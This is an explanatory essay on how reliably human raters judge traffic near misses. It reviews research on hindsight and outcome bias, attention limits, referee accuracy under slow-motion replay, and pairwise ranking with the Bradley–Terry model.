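This is the best evidence so far that graded near misses contain information about crashes, but it mainly shows that the two kinds of event resemble each other. Some of the resemblance may come from the grading. If raters call a near miss severe because the vehicles were closing fast with little time left, the severe ones will look more like crashes. The comparison also doesn't show that drivers or junctions with more severe near misses go on to have more crashes.

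The evidence is thinnest for scenes like the left turn with a cyclist and a pedestrian. The 100-car study recorded 27 near misses and two crashes in which an oncoming vehicle turned across the driver's path, and six near misses and no crashes with pedestrians. These are too few events to tell whether raters judge such scenes correctly.

### Testing the grades against later crashes

A better test would collect the ratings before the crashes happen. Researchers could film 100 junctions, have raters grade the near misses without seeing the junctions' accident histories, and keep the grades sealed. After three years, they would count the crashes at each junction and compare the counts with the grades.

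Suppose the junctions average two crashes a year each, or 600 in total. A single junction would be useless as a test, because chance alone could easily give it four crashes or eight. Fifty junctions are much more informative. If the grades were unrelated to crashes and the junctions were otherwise alike, the worse-graded half and the better-graded half would typically differ by about 24 crashes. If the worse-graded half had 350 crashes and the other half had 250, that would be strong evidence that the grades measured something real.

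The researchers would have to adjust for traffic, since busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, and analyse different kinds of conflict separately. They should also check whether the grades predict crashes better than cheaper measures. For example, *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) compares harsh braking recorded by connected vehicles with crash records, and concludes that it can give an early sign of where risk is rising. If a count of harsh braking predicted crashes as well as the grades did, highway agencies would have little reason to pay for raters.

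If the researchers kept each rater's grades separate, they could check directly whether the raters who agreed most with their colleagues also made the best predictions, or whether some of the dissenters had been right.

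## Does knowing how a scene ended change the judgement?

Raters who watch a clip to the end all learn how the scene ended, and this could shift their judgements in the same direction. People who grade near misses know that nobody was hurt, and crash investigators know that somebody was. If knowing the outcome affects their judgements, raters can agree closely and still be wrong.

Knowing how a scene ended can change how likely a rater thinks that ending was, and how they judge the decisions that led to it. Suppose the left-turning car had hit the cyclist. A rater who sees the collision and decides it was likely all along may be showing hindsight bias. Another rater may think the collision was just as unlikely as before but think worse of the driver's decision to turn because of it, which is outcome bias.

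### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in 1975. Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage. Fischhoff split the others into four groups and gave each group an added sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so most of these students read a false ending.

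In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the ending but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The increase was still 9.2 points.

Reading an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose people who don't know how a traffic encounter ended would give it a 10% chance of a crash, or odds of 1 to 9. If the same doubling applied, raters who saw a crash would put the odds at 2 to 9, an 18% chance. Raters who saw a harmless ending would put the odds of no crash at 18 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, which leaves a 5% chance of a crash. The first group would judge a crash over three times as likely as the second group would. The doubling comes from stories about wars, riots and patients, so the effect could be larger or smaller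 for traffic.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether endings also affect judgements of a decision when its risks are known. They gave 20 students a series of medical cases with stated probabilities. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart operation that should add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the doctor's decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

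Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated the decision 0.70 points higher when it ended well. The design probably understated the effect, because the same students rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answers. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people, avoided this problem by giving the two versions to different people, and also found that the outcome affected their ratings.

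### Crashes in text and in animation

The students in Fischhoff's and Baron and Hershey's studies read about events, whereas most raters of traffic scenes watch them. Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006), in *The Propensity Effect*, compared reading with watching, using animations made for real court cases. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say* describes two animations, both showing the road from above. In one, which lasted 19 seconds, a car tried to overtake an 18-wheeler and hit an oncoming truck. In the other, which lasted 11 seconds, a truck avoided a slow vehicle and hit a bus.

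The 117 students either watched the animations or read descriptions with diagrams. Some learned about the crash, while others got a version that stopped before it. All estimated the chances of each possible outcome, and the researchers told those who knew about the crash to disregard it. Hindsight bias was more than twice as strong for the animations as for the descriptions.

This result is worrying for anyone who asks people to judge video, but animations differ from dashcam footage. An animation shows the whole road from above and can make an expert's guess about a car's position look like a fact. A dashcam shows much less, so raters may find it harder to believe they would have seen the crash coming.

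Stopping the clip before the crash hides the outcome but can create a different problem. *Concerns raised about the use of computer animations in court* (Jarrett, 2006) describes research in which people whose animation stopped just before impact thought a crash was more likely than any other group did, including people who had watched the crash happen. Roese, Fessel and colleagues named this the propensity effect. It appeared only when people saw an animation that stopped close to the crash.

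In *The Visualization Trap*, Roese and Vohs (2010) think viewers mistake the ease of following a moving object for knowledge of where it will end up. The effect disappeared when people paged through still images of the same events at their own pace. But still images hide speed, as the Karlsruhe photographs did.

The viewers' confidence may have been justified, since both animations ended in a serious crash. To test for overconfidence, researchers would need to show viewers near misses that look just as bad when the clip stops. If viewers also gave those a 90% chance of a crash, the propensity effect would be a serious problem for raters.

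In *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents* (Calvillo and Gomes, 2010), people stopped eight animations when they became certain of a crash. Another group watched each animation to the end first, then stopped it when they thought a new viewer would be certain. The second group stopped closer to the crash. Calvillo and Gomes call this hindsight bias, but if knowing the ending made a crash look more predictable, the second group should have stopped earlier. The result seems to fit the propensity effect better, because first-time viewers became certain sooner than the second group expected.

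### Bias or new information?

*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (Xiang, Zhang and Yan, 2025) used real videos that drivers had posted online. In each clip, the car was driving itself under a person's supervision when it did something abnormal, such as weaving, braking sharply or changing lanes badly. The researchers chose 40 clips at random and made a second version of each that stopped 0.4 seconds before the event. Different people rated the two versions for riskiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

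The average score was 4.01 for the shortened clips and 4.61 for the full ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). This difference doesn't measure bias, because raters of the full clips had good reasons to give higher scores. They had seen the car make a mistake, and nobody had asked them to ignore it. Only 61 of the 189 people who saw a shortened clip expected anything to happen, so the last few seconds probably gave most viewers new information.

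A study could separate hindsight bias from the effect of new information by adding a third group, who would watch the full clip but rate how risky the situation had been 0.4 seconds before the event. If their average rating was 4.3, about half of the 0.6-point increase would come from hindsight bias and the rest from new information.

Two other details make the 0.6-point gap hard to interpret. People who saw a shortened clip rated the probability and the danger of an emergency before they rated overall risk, while the others rated overall risk straight away. The researchers also rejected people who gave wrong answers about the weather or the number of roads, but they asked only people who had seen a shortened clip and expected no event. If they collected 240 surveys for each version, as the totals imply, they rejected 51 for the shortened clips and only 8 for the full ones. Many of the 51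 had probably noticed no danger and given low scores, so including them might have made the gap larger.

For the shortened clips, overall risk scores also depended much more on how dangerous people thought an emergency would be than on how likely they thought it was. Hindsight bias is an error in judging probability, so much of it might not show up in a single risk score.

### When a near miss looks like a success

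A near miss ends with nobody hurt. For people who know that ending, hindsight bias should make harm look less likely than it was, and outcome bias should make the driver look better. That would fit Lightburn's suspicion about why her students graded conflicts too low.

The best direct evidence comes from pilots. Walmsley and Gilbey (2019), in *Understanding the past*, studied how pilots judge flights into bad weather. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports that 142 pilots read about others who weren't qualified to fly on instruments but took off in doubtful conditions. Some of these flights were uneventful. In others, the pilot flew into poor visibility by mistake and then either turned back safely or crashed.

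The participants thought the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk, although the take-offs were identical. They judged the close calls much like the uneventful flights.

In one sense, readers were right to judge the close call and the uneventful flight alike, because the decision to take off was the same in both. By that standard, their only mistake was to judge the crash differently. But the pilot in the close call needed much more luck to get home than the one who never lost visibility, and a reader who treats both as ordinary safe flights misses a warning about the risk of flying in that kind of weather.

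Walmsley and Gilbey worry that this "may reinforce risky behaviour". Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions in organisations, similarly argue that people who get away with a risk tend to count it as a success and become more willing to take it again. In Walmsley and Gilbey's own study, however, the ending that pilots read had no apparent influence on their later decisions. Reading about a stranger's close call may well affect people less than having one.

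People don't always see a narrow escape as a success. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment by Ana Martins and colleagues with 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments. The pilots rated the same decisions as worse and riskier when the flight ended badly than when it was uneventful. The bad endings included an abandoned landing and an emergency manoeuvre to escape a downdraft. People may see turning back from cloud as good judgement and escaping a downdraft as a sign of trouble, but neither experiment tested this.

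### Do professionals do better?

Courts have the same problem as raters whenever they decide whether someone was negligent. They know that harm occurred, but the law tells them to judge what the person should have known beforehand. American lawyers often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which people should take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

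Suppose it costs $50,000 to guard against a flood that would do $1 million of damage. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 5%. A juror whose estimate rises from 4% to 6% because they know the flood happened will judge someone who skipped the precaution negligent rather than careful. A small bias can therefore have a large effect near a threshold, such as the cut-off between two severity grades.

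Kamin and Rachlinski tested this with 76 students in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some heard a planning meeting about whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge for floods during the winter. Others heard a trial held after the city had decided not to and a flood had damaged a bakery. According to *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of those who heard the meeting favoured hiring someone, while 57% of those who heard the trial favoured holding the city liable.

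Sympathy for the bakery could explain some of the gap, because only the trial had a victim asking for compensation. But people at the trial also estimated a higher probability of a flood, as hindsight bias predicts.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges do better than students. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case with or without its ending. Judges who knew the ending thought the harm was more foreseeable and more often found negligence. The judges in the study were early in their careers, with at most eight years of trial experience.

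*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test of professionals. In its first study, 633 lawyers, judges and other insolvency specialists read about a chief executive's risky plan to rescue a company. Half of them also read that the company went bankrupt. Those who knew this estimated that bankruptcy had been 52% likely beforehand, compared with 48% for the others. They also rated the plan 1.4 points worse on an 11-point scale. The differences were about 0.2 standard deviations for the probability and about 0.7 for the rating of the plan.

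So these professionals were quite good at setting the ending aside when they estimated probability, but much worse when they judged the decision. The instructions may explain some of this, because the researchers told participants to ignore the bankruptcy only for the probability question. Some of the harsher ratings may also have been reasonable. The case was only about 400 words long, and an experienced insolvency lawyer might take the bankruptcy as a sign that the plan had flaws the summary left out. Baron and Hershey had ruled out this explanation in their own study by telling the students the probabilities.

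Strohmaier and colleagues also cite studies in which judges resisted the bias. In one, judges deciding whether the police had good grounds for a search were able to ignore what the search had found.

### How a bad ending turns into blame

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments, with 2,043 participants in total, on how endings affect blame. They tested two stories in five ways each. In one story, a farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. The season is either dry or ends in a flood that kills three people. In the other, a man tests a repaired car by speeding through a junction on a usually deserted road, and either meets nobody or hits another car.

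People who knew about the bad ending thought that harm had been more likely, and that the person had been more negligent and deserved more blame and punishment. A statistical analysis suggested that people who knew about the flood blamed the farmer more because they thought she had less reason to expect a dry year, and so should have known about the risk. Much of what looks like outcome bias may therefore start as hindsight bias. However, about two-thirds of the effect on punishment remained after accounting for perceived probability and negligence.

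Most people apparently think that the ending shouldn't affect judgements of probability or blame, even though it does when they see only one version, which suggests that the effect is a bias. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this by showing people both endings side by side. In the flood story, about four in five gave the two farmers practically the same probability of a flood. For the speeding driver, 90% rated both versions the same for negligence and 86% did so for blame, but only 48% did so for punishment. Some may have matched their answers just to look consistent, but many still chose different punishments despite the same pressure.

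### When the ending is real evidence

Raters shouldn't always ignore an ending. Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which it is useful evidence.

Knowing how a scene ended can justify changing the judgement when the rater knew less than the decision-maker. A rater watching a video of a left turn might think the cyclist was dangerously close, then see the car clear the cyclist's path with two seconds to spare. The gap was always large enough but looked smaller on video, so the rater should lower the estimate of risk. If the car got through only because the cyclist happened to brake, it was lucky, and the estimate shouldn't fall. The rater needs to ask whether the ending revealed a fact about the earlier moment or only what happened next.

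Even a fact about the earlier moment may be irrelevant to judging someone's conduct. If a parked van hid a cyclist from a driver, the cyclist's position affects how likely a collision was, but not whether the driver should have foreseen it.

The other situation is when someone will face many similar decisions. Suppose a planner is either good, with one crash per 1,000 difficult turns, or bad, with 20 per 1,000, and that both are equally likely at first. If it crashes on its first turn, the chance that it is bad rises from 50% to 95%:

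0.020 ÷ (0.020 + 0.001) = 0.95

If it gets through safely, the chance falls only to 49.5%:

0.980 ÷ (0.980 + 0.999) = 0.495

The chance would fall to 10% only after about 115 safe turns in a row. A crash is therefore strong evidence about a planner, while one harmless ending is almost no evidence. People who read a near miss as a success give it far too much weight. An engineer would learn far more from how close the planner came to a crash.

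### Which remedies work

Telling people to ignore the ending is the easiest remedy, but it mostly fails. It made little difference to Fischhoff's students, and viewers of the crash animations showed a strong bias despite the instruction. In one version of Kamin and Rachlinski's trial, the judge warned people about hindsight and asked them to consider other outcomes, but this had no significant effect. Kamin and Rachlinski also review earlier experiments in which warnings, rewards and encouragement to try harder failed.

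Kneer and Skoczeń tested three stronger remedies. The table shows how far the bad ending shifted people's judgements in the flood story, in standard deviations:

| Remedy | Probability of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimate the probability before learning the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learn which happened | not significant | not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
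| Hear an expert put the chance at 5% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The expert's estimate worked best overall, and the shifts in probability and negligence in that row were too small to be statistically significant. Even so, over half of the participants put the probability above the expert's 5%. This remedy is also hard to use for near misses, because nobody knows the true chance of a crash in a particular encounter, which is what the rater is there to estimate. An organiser could at least give raters a rough figure for the type of conflict from a source like the 100-car study.

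It is much easier to consider the other ending. A rater could describe how the left turn might have ended if the driver had looked away for half a second. But Kneer and Skoczeń showed only that this brings judgements of scenes with good and bad endings closer together, and both could still be inaccurate. Someone who has just imagined a cyclist's death might overrate the danger of a fairly ordinary encounter.

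In both stories, people who were asked for the probability first answered again after learning the ending, and the table shows those second answers. By that measure the remedy looks weak, and the results for the speeding driver were mixed. In his story, the effect on probability and negligence was no longer significant, but the effect on blame was 0.68, compared with 0.52 without the remedy. The first answers could not have been biased by an ending people hadn't seen, so an organiser who wants an estimate free of that bias can keep the first answer and not let raters change it.

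Raters should also write that answer down, because people misremember their own predictions. Walmsley and Gilbey had another 62 pilots predict how three flights would end. Ten days later, they told the pilots the endings and asked them to recall their predictions. The pilots tended to remember giving the actual ending a higher probability than they had, especially when the flight had crashed.

For video, hiding the outcome means pausing the clip. If it stops just before the closest approach, the motion may make a crash look inevitable, which is the propensity effect. It is better to pause when the driver has to decide what to do, such as when a left-turning driver commits to the turn. Waymo's raters do something similar, but what happens next isn't hidden from them.

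The rater can answer the questions about likelihood and conduct at the pause, then watch the rest to record what happened. The rater still needs the full clip to assign grades like Virginia Tech's, which are based on the lowest time to collision (TTC).

Pausing a clip before it ends does little to hide the outcome if raters know where the clips came from. Raters who know that every clip is a near miss also know that none ends in a crash. To hide the ending properly, an organiser would have to mix in crashes and ordinary driving, and not tell the raters how many there were of each.

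## Do expertise and video replay help when many people are moving?

Even a rater who doesn't know how a scene ended has to keep track of everyone in it. *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988) tested how well seven students could track several moving objects at once. The students saw ten identical crosses on a screen. Between one and five flashed to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved around at random. The students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and pressed a key when a target briefly turned into a square. With five targets, they responded correctly 86% of the time.

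The number of moving objects a person can track depends on how fast they move, though many researchers came to believe in a fixed limit of about four. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, had people follow between one and eight of 16 moving circles and find the highest speed at which they could keep up. They could follow as many as eight slow circles but only one very fast one. Adding a second target lowered the top speed by 30%.

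Crowding makes the task harder too. *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* (Adamian, Akalan and Andersen, 2026) reports two experiments in which people followed four discs among identical ones. Accuracy fell from 97% to 82% when the discs moved almost three times as fast, and from 86% to 77% when the number of other discs rose from four to twelve. Brain recordings showed that people paid just as much attention to the four discs in the harder versions. They probably lost track because more discs passed close to one another.

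Road users are easier to tell apart than identical discs, and some of them move together. Alzahabi and Cain (2021), in *Ensemble perception during multiple-object tracking*, found that people can follow about four groups of objects, however many are in each group, so a rater could follow a line of cars as one group. But judging safety also requires knowing how the actors move in relation to each other. In a scene with six actors, a rater who follows four can check only six of the fifteen pairs.

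Drivers have similar trouble at real junctions. In *Measuring Driver Perception*, Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) recorded where 13 drivers looked during 91 left turns at complex urban junctions. The drivers looked at or very near 73% of the relevant road users, but a minute later they could pick out only 36% of them from a set of pictures. They surely forgot some, and the recognition test had weaknesses, so they probably noticed more than 36%.

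### Looking without noticing

People can also miss something in plain view because they are attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, many people counting basketball passes in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes a medical version in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for suspicious nodules. Only four noticed a gorilla added to the scans, though none of the novices did.

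People miss things that are relevant to their task as well as irrelevant ones, such as a gorilla. Viewers of handball and basketball clips often fail to notice an unmarked player even when they have to choose who should receive the next pass, according to *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*.

Expertise seems to help less than one might hope. In a simulated traffic stop described in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, about 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. The difference is large, but it comes from one experiment. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it was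 not much larger when the item was relevant to the experts' field. Many of the studies were small, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

Replay should help with both problems. A rater could follow the cyclist the first time and the pedestrian the second. But this only works if the rater looks somewhere else on the second viewing. Someone who has already decided the scene is about the car and the cyclist may watch the same pair again.

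### Thirty-three hockey officials and fifty clips

Refereeing is a useful test of expertise and replay because referees judge fast scenes against written rules, and researchers can show many of them the same clip. In one study, 33 professional officials from the Swedish Hockey League judged 50 clips, each about ten seconds long. They saw each clip three times and had 20 seconds to name the offence and the penalty. They agreed more on the offence (Fleiss' kappa 0.63) than on the penalty (0.35).

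Part of the gap comes from the rulebook. In one clip, the officials could correctly have called checking from behind, boarding, charging or an illegal check to the head. Each offence allows a different set of penalties, so officials who choose different offences may have to choose different penalties. An official who already has a penalty in mind may also pick the offence that permits it.

But in several clips, nearly all the officials named the same offence and still disagreed about the penalty, with answers ranging from no penalty to a match penalty, which removes the player from the game. The overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 may overstate their disagreement, because it counts a disagreement between neighbouring penalties as heavily as one between the extremes.

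Experience awarding penalties made little difference. The group included 19 linesmen, who don't decide penalties during games. Their kappa for penalties was 0.35, compared with 0.38 for the referees.

By contrast, the traffic teams at Malmö disagreed mostly about which events to record. The hockey officials didn't have to find the incidents, because a panel had chosen clips that each showed a clear, self-contained one. Their kappa of 0.63 is therefore weak evidence of how well they would agree on what to penalise in a whole game, where they would have to notice each incident first.

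### How often do elite referees get it right?

*Visual search behaviors of association football referees during assessment of foul play* (Spitz, Put and colleagues, 2016) measured accuracy rather than agreement, by comparing the decisions of 39 Belgian football referees with those of an expert panel. Twenty of the referees worked in the top two professional divisions, and the other 19 had never refereed professionally. Both groups watched 20 staged incidents filmed from beside the goal, half in open play and half at corner kicks. For each incident, they decided whether there was a foul, how play should restart, and whether to show a card.

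| Decision | Elite referees | Lower-level referees |
|---|---|---|
| Open play: foul and restart | 54.5% | 49.5% |
| Open play: card | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Corner kick: foul and restart | 69.5% | 56.8% |
| Corner kick: card | 82.5% | 82.6% |

Only the differences for cards in open play and for fouls at corner kicks were statistically significant. The often-quoted gap of 61% to 45% is the largest of the four differences. With ten open-play clips, that gap amounts to fewer than two clips per referee.

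"Right" here means the verdict of three former international referees. The researchers kept only clips on which all three agreed, which removed the cases where the right answer was least clear. The elite referees still disagreed with the panel about the card in 39% of the open-play clips.

It is also unclear how much experience contributed to the elite referees' better results. They had refereed for 16 years on average, and the lower-level referees for 12. Leagues promote referees who make good decisions, so the elite referees may have been better to begin with.

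A newer study, *Visual search behavior and decision-making in expert and less-experienced football referees* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2026), found no clear difference in accuracy between 15 national-level and 15 low-grade Chinese referees who judged 30 clips from real matches. When players were competing for the ball, the national-level referees chose the right card 79% of the time and the low-grade referees 76%. The national-level referees chose it about a second faster. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy, and the ten handball clips were too easy to reveal one, since every referee judged them all correctly.

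### Errors of seeing and errors of judgement

Spitz and colleagues also tracked the Belgian referees' eyes to find out whether those who made mistakes had missed the contact or had seen it and misjudged it. The researchers counted a mistake as an error of perception if the referee had looked at the point of contact for less than a second in total, and as an error of categorisation if the referee had looked for longer. In the second case, the referee had probably seen the contact but applied the rules differently from the panel.

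In open play, the elite referees made at least one mistake in 54% of the clips. Categorisation errors accounted for 42 percentage points of this and perception errors for 12. At corner kicks, the two kinds of error were equally common, at 20% each. The one-second threshold is arbitrary, and a person can look at something without noticing it, so some of the categorisation errors may have been perception errors.

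Still, the difference makes sense. The open-play clips showed three or four players, while at a corner six or seven attackers and as many defenders crowded in front of the goal. Any defender could have fouled any attacker, so even six of each make 36 pairs to watch, more than anyone can follow.

Slow motion helps most where finding the incident is difficult. In a later experiment with staged fouls, referees chose the right foul decision and restart 67% of the time in slow motion and 56% in real time. The gain came mainly at corner kicks. Slow motion made no difference to their accuracy on cards. This pattern would make sense if slow motion gives referees time to find the right pair of players but doesn't help them judge how serious the contact was.

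### Does slow motion make referees harsher?

Slow motion could make a tackle look deliberate, because the player seems to have more time to think. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues) describes an American experiment in which people watched a shooting during an attempted robbery. The odds of a unanimous murder verdict were four times as high among juries that saw the shooting only in slow motion.

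To see whether slow motion also affected referees, researchers showed 88 elite referees from five countries 60 tackles from European matches. Each referee saw every tackle once, half of them in real time and half at a quarter of the speed. The referees matched an expert panel's choice of card 63% of the time in slow motion and 61% in real time, a difference that could be due to chance. But the odds of a more severe card were about 2.5 times as high in slow motion.

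Accuracy and severity can come apart like this because mistakes have a direction. For a typical referee and clip, the published statistical model implies these choices:

| Panel's verdict | Speed | No card | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow card | Real time | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Yellow card | Slow motion | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| Red card | Real time | 1% | 58% | 41% |
| Red card | Slow motion | Under 1% | 37% | 63% |

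When the panel chose a yellow card, slow motion didn't change how often referees agreed with it, but replaced lenient mistakes with harsh ones. When the panel chose a red card, slow motion brought referees closer to its verdict, which shows that a harsher decision is not always a worse one. These figures overstate the gain in accuracy, which was only two percentage points across all referees and clips.

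However, the panel isn't a neutral standard on this question. Its two members could watch the tackles at both speeds and knew what the original referee had decided. If slow motion made them harsher too, harsh decisions would be scored as correct. Spitz and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because slow motion would then have raised overall accuracy.

In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, Mather and Breivik (2020) reached a different conclusion with 80 officials from the top two English divisions. The study used 20 incidents that the original referee had penalised with only a free kick, 20 with a yellow card and 20 with a red. In slow motion, the officials judged the yellow-card incidents less severely than in real time, and the red-card incidents more severely. They called the contact deliberate 54% of the time in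 slow motion and 56% in real time, so there was no sign that slow motion made players' actions look more intentional.

The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Spitz and colleagues | Mather and Breivik |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 88 referees | 31 referees, 49 assistant referees |
| Viewings before answering | One | Two |
| Real-time clip | About 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
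| Slow-motion clip | About 12 seconds, showing the same action | 6 seconds, showing a quarter as much action |
| How incidents were sorted by severity | Expert panel | Original referee's decision |
| What the analysis compared | Each referee's individual decisions | Average scores for each incident |

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably the clips. The European referees saw the same action at both speeds, but slow motion gave them four times as long to look at it. The English officials had equal viewing time, but their real-time clips showed more of the build-up. Neither experiment changed the speed alone. To do that, a study would need to show one group three seconds of action four times at normal speed and another group the same three seconds once in slow motion.

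The sharper distinction between yellow and red cards may not reflect better judgement. After the experiment, a panel of senior referees judged the same incidents. The officials agreed with the panel 55.4% of the time in slow motion and 55.0% in real time. If slow motion had helped them tell moderate offences from serious ones, they should have agreed with the panel more often. Mather and Breivik say that these decisions have no ground truth.

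The two teams also give different advice on slow motion. Football's video protocol in 2019 recommended it for facts, such as where contact occurred, and normal speed for the intensity of an offence. Spitz and colleagues, who were funded by European football's governing body, would use only real-time footage to judge how dangerous a tackle was. Mather and Breivik think football could relax its restriction on slow motion. The evidence for slow motion is strongest for factual questions, such as which players touched, and its effect on judgements of severity remains uncertain after both experiments.

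Slowing down a replay doesn't always improve judgments, even on factual questions. In *Influence of Video Speeds on Visual Behavior and Decision-Making of Amateur Assistant Referees Judging Offside Events*, amateur assistant referees made about as many offside errors at every speed tested, but at the fastest speed they became too reluctant to raise the flag.

### Where the camera stands

Replay can also offer a different view. Studies of real matches disagree on the best distance for judging a foul. At the 2009 Confederations Cup, referees made the fewest mistakes from 11 to 15 metres away. In Brazilian youth matches, they did best from 20 to 25 metres. These studies can't separate the effect of distance from the difficulty of the call, because referees judged different fouls at each distance.

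In *That was a foul!*, Vater, Schnyder and Müller (2024) recreated 18 match incidents as animations. Ten amateur referees judged every incident from three angles and from 5, 15 and 25 metres away. Neither angle nor distance changed their overall accuracy, though they were less certain at 25 metres. With only ten referees, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The virtual camera also made the referees' job easier by always pointing at the foul. A referee on the pitch might be looking elsewhere or have another player in the way. Each animation also had only four to seven players. The result suggests that viewing angle matters little once someone has found the incident and can see it clearly. It doesn't show that one camera is enough for a crowded junction, where a van could hide a cyclist.

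The referees did best with real close-up footage in slow motion. But they watched it after judging nine animated versions of each incident, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Vater and colleagues chose this order so that referees wouldn't remember the close-ups while judging the animations. The close-ups also differed from the animations in speed, zoom and realism all at once.

### Predicting what happens next

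Driving researchers can use a hazard prediction test to assess expertise. A video filmed from a moving car cuts to black just as a hazard begins to develop, and the viewer has to say what happens next. Researchers can check the answer against the rest of the recording, so they don't have to rely on a panel's verdict.

Ventsislavova and Crundall's *The hazard prediction test* describes a test made from 15 clips filmed around Nottingham. In one clip, a car in the mirror disappears into the blind spot as it starts to overtake. Drivers who had held a licence for at least a year predicted 54.9% of the hazards, compared with 45.6% for learners and newer drivers. In a second, multiple-choice version, learners scored 72%, novices 79%, drivers with up to six years' experience 89%, and those with more than six years 90%, so most of the benefit of experience seems to come early.

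The timing of the cut mattered much more than the viewer's experience. People predicted 72% of hazards when the clip ended just as the hazard appeared, 51% when it ended 0.6 seconds earlier, and only 29% when it ended 1.2 seconds earlier. An organiser who pauses a video of a near miss early to hide its ending may therefore also remove the evidence an expert would use.

Better prediction didn't lead to clearly different danger ratings. After each answer, the drivers rated from 1 to 7 how hazardous the event would be. In the first version, the ratings of experienced and inexperienced drivers did not differ significantly. In the multiple-choice version, learners' ratings averaged 4.5 and the most experienced drivers' averaged 3.7. The experienced drivers might have been right that they could handle these situations, or they might have become too relaxed about them. The test can't show which,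 because what happened next reveals whether a prediction was right but not how likely a crash was.

Ventsislavova and Crundall acknowledge that other attempts to separate safe drivers from unsafe ones with hazard tests have failed. An earlier experiment found that the test needs to cut to black to separate the groups, because leaving the last frame on the screen gives novices time to find the clues. Experts apparently have an advantage partly because they look in the right place at the right moment. A novice who can pause and rewind needs that skill less, so replay may narrow the gap between experts and everyone else.

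### From fouls to near misses

The referees' 61% measures how well they apply a shared convention, so it can't be used to estimate how accurately experts judge danger. The rules of football require somebody to decide whether a tackle was reckless, and nothing beyond those rules and their accepted interpretation could prove a unanimous expert panel wrong. But a unanimous panel could be wrong about the chance that a car would hit a cyclist, because that chance doesn't depend on what the panel thinks.

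The hockey results may be more informative. Professional officials with a detailed rulebook and three viewings agreed fairly well about what had happened but much less about how severely to punish it. Near-miss raters could easily have the same problem, because they also have to turn an event into a grade. Training like the Swedish traffic observers' gives raters a more explicit way to do this than officials have for many hockey penalties.

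Slow motion needs more caution in traffic than in football. A football referee mainly has to decide whether a tackle was careless, reckless or excessively forceful, but a traffic rater has to estimate speed, and slowing the video distorts the impression of it. Traffic raters also have to be careful with outcome bias, because a replay still shows them when a scene ended harmlessly.

Replay is most useful when it lets the rater measure something. Suppose the left turn was filmed at 30 frames per second. A rater could watch it once at normal speed, then step through it twice, first for the car and the cyclist, then for the car and the pedestrian. If 15 frames pass between the car leaving the cyclist's path and the cyclist arriving, the gap was half a second. An untrained person could count those frames as well as an expert. It is much harder to judge how often a gap like that ends in a collision,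 and neither a referee's experience nor another replay provides the answer.

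## Does pairwise ranking capture the risk in a near miss?

A rater who can't say how often a half-second gap ends in a collision may still be able to say which of two gaps was more dangerous. But engineers often need to know how much more dangerous one near miss was than another, and order alone doesn't show that.

### What the Bradley–Terry model recovers

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of an item's Bradley–Terry strength, called its score. If A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), then:

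chance that a rater chooses A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Turned around, the formula gives the gap between the scores:

s(A) − s(B) = ln(share who choose A ÷ share who choose B)

If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the gap between them is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap would be the same whether B was slightly slow to pull away or nearly killed a cyclist, because the formula uses only the raters' choices and so measures how consistently people prefer A.

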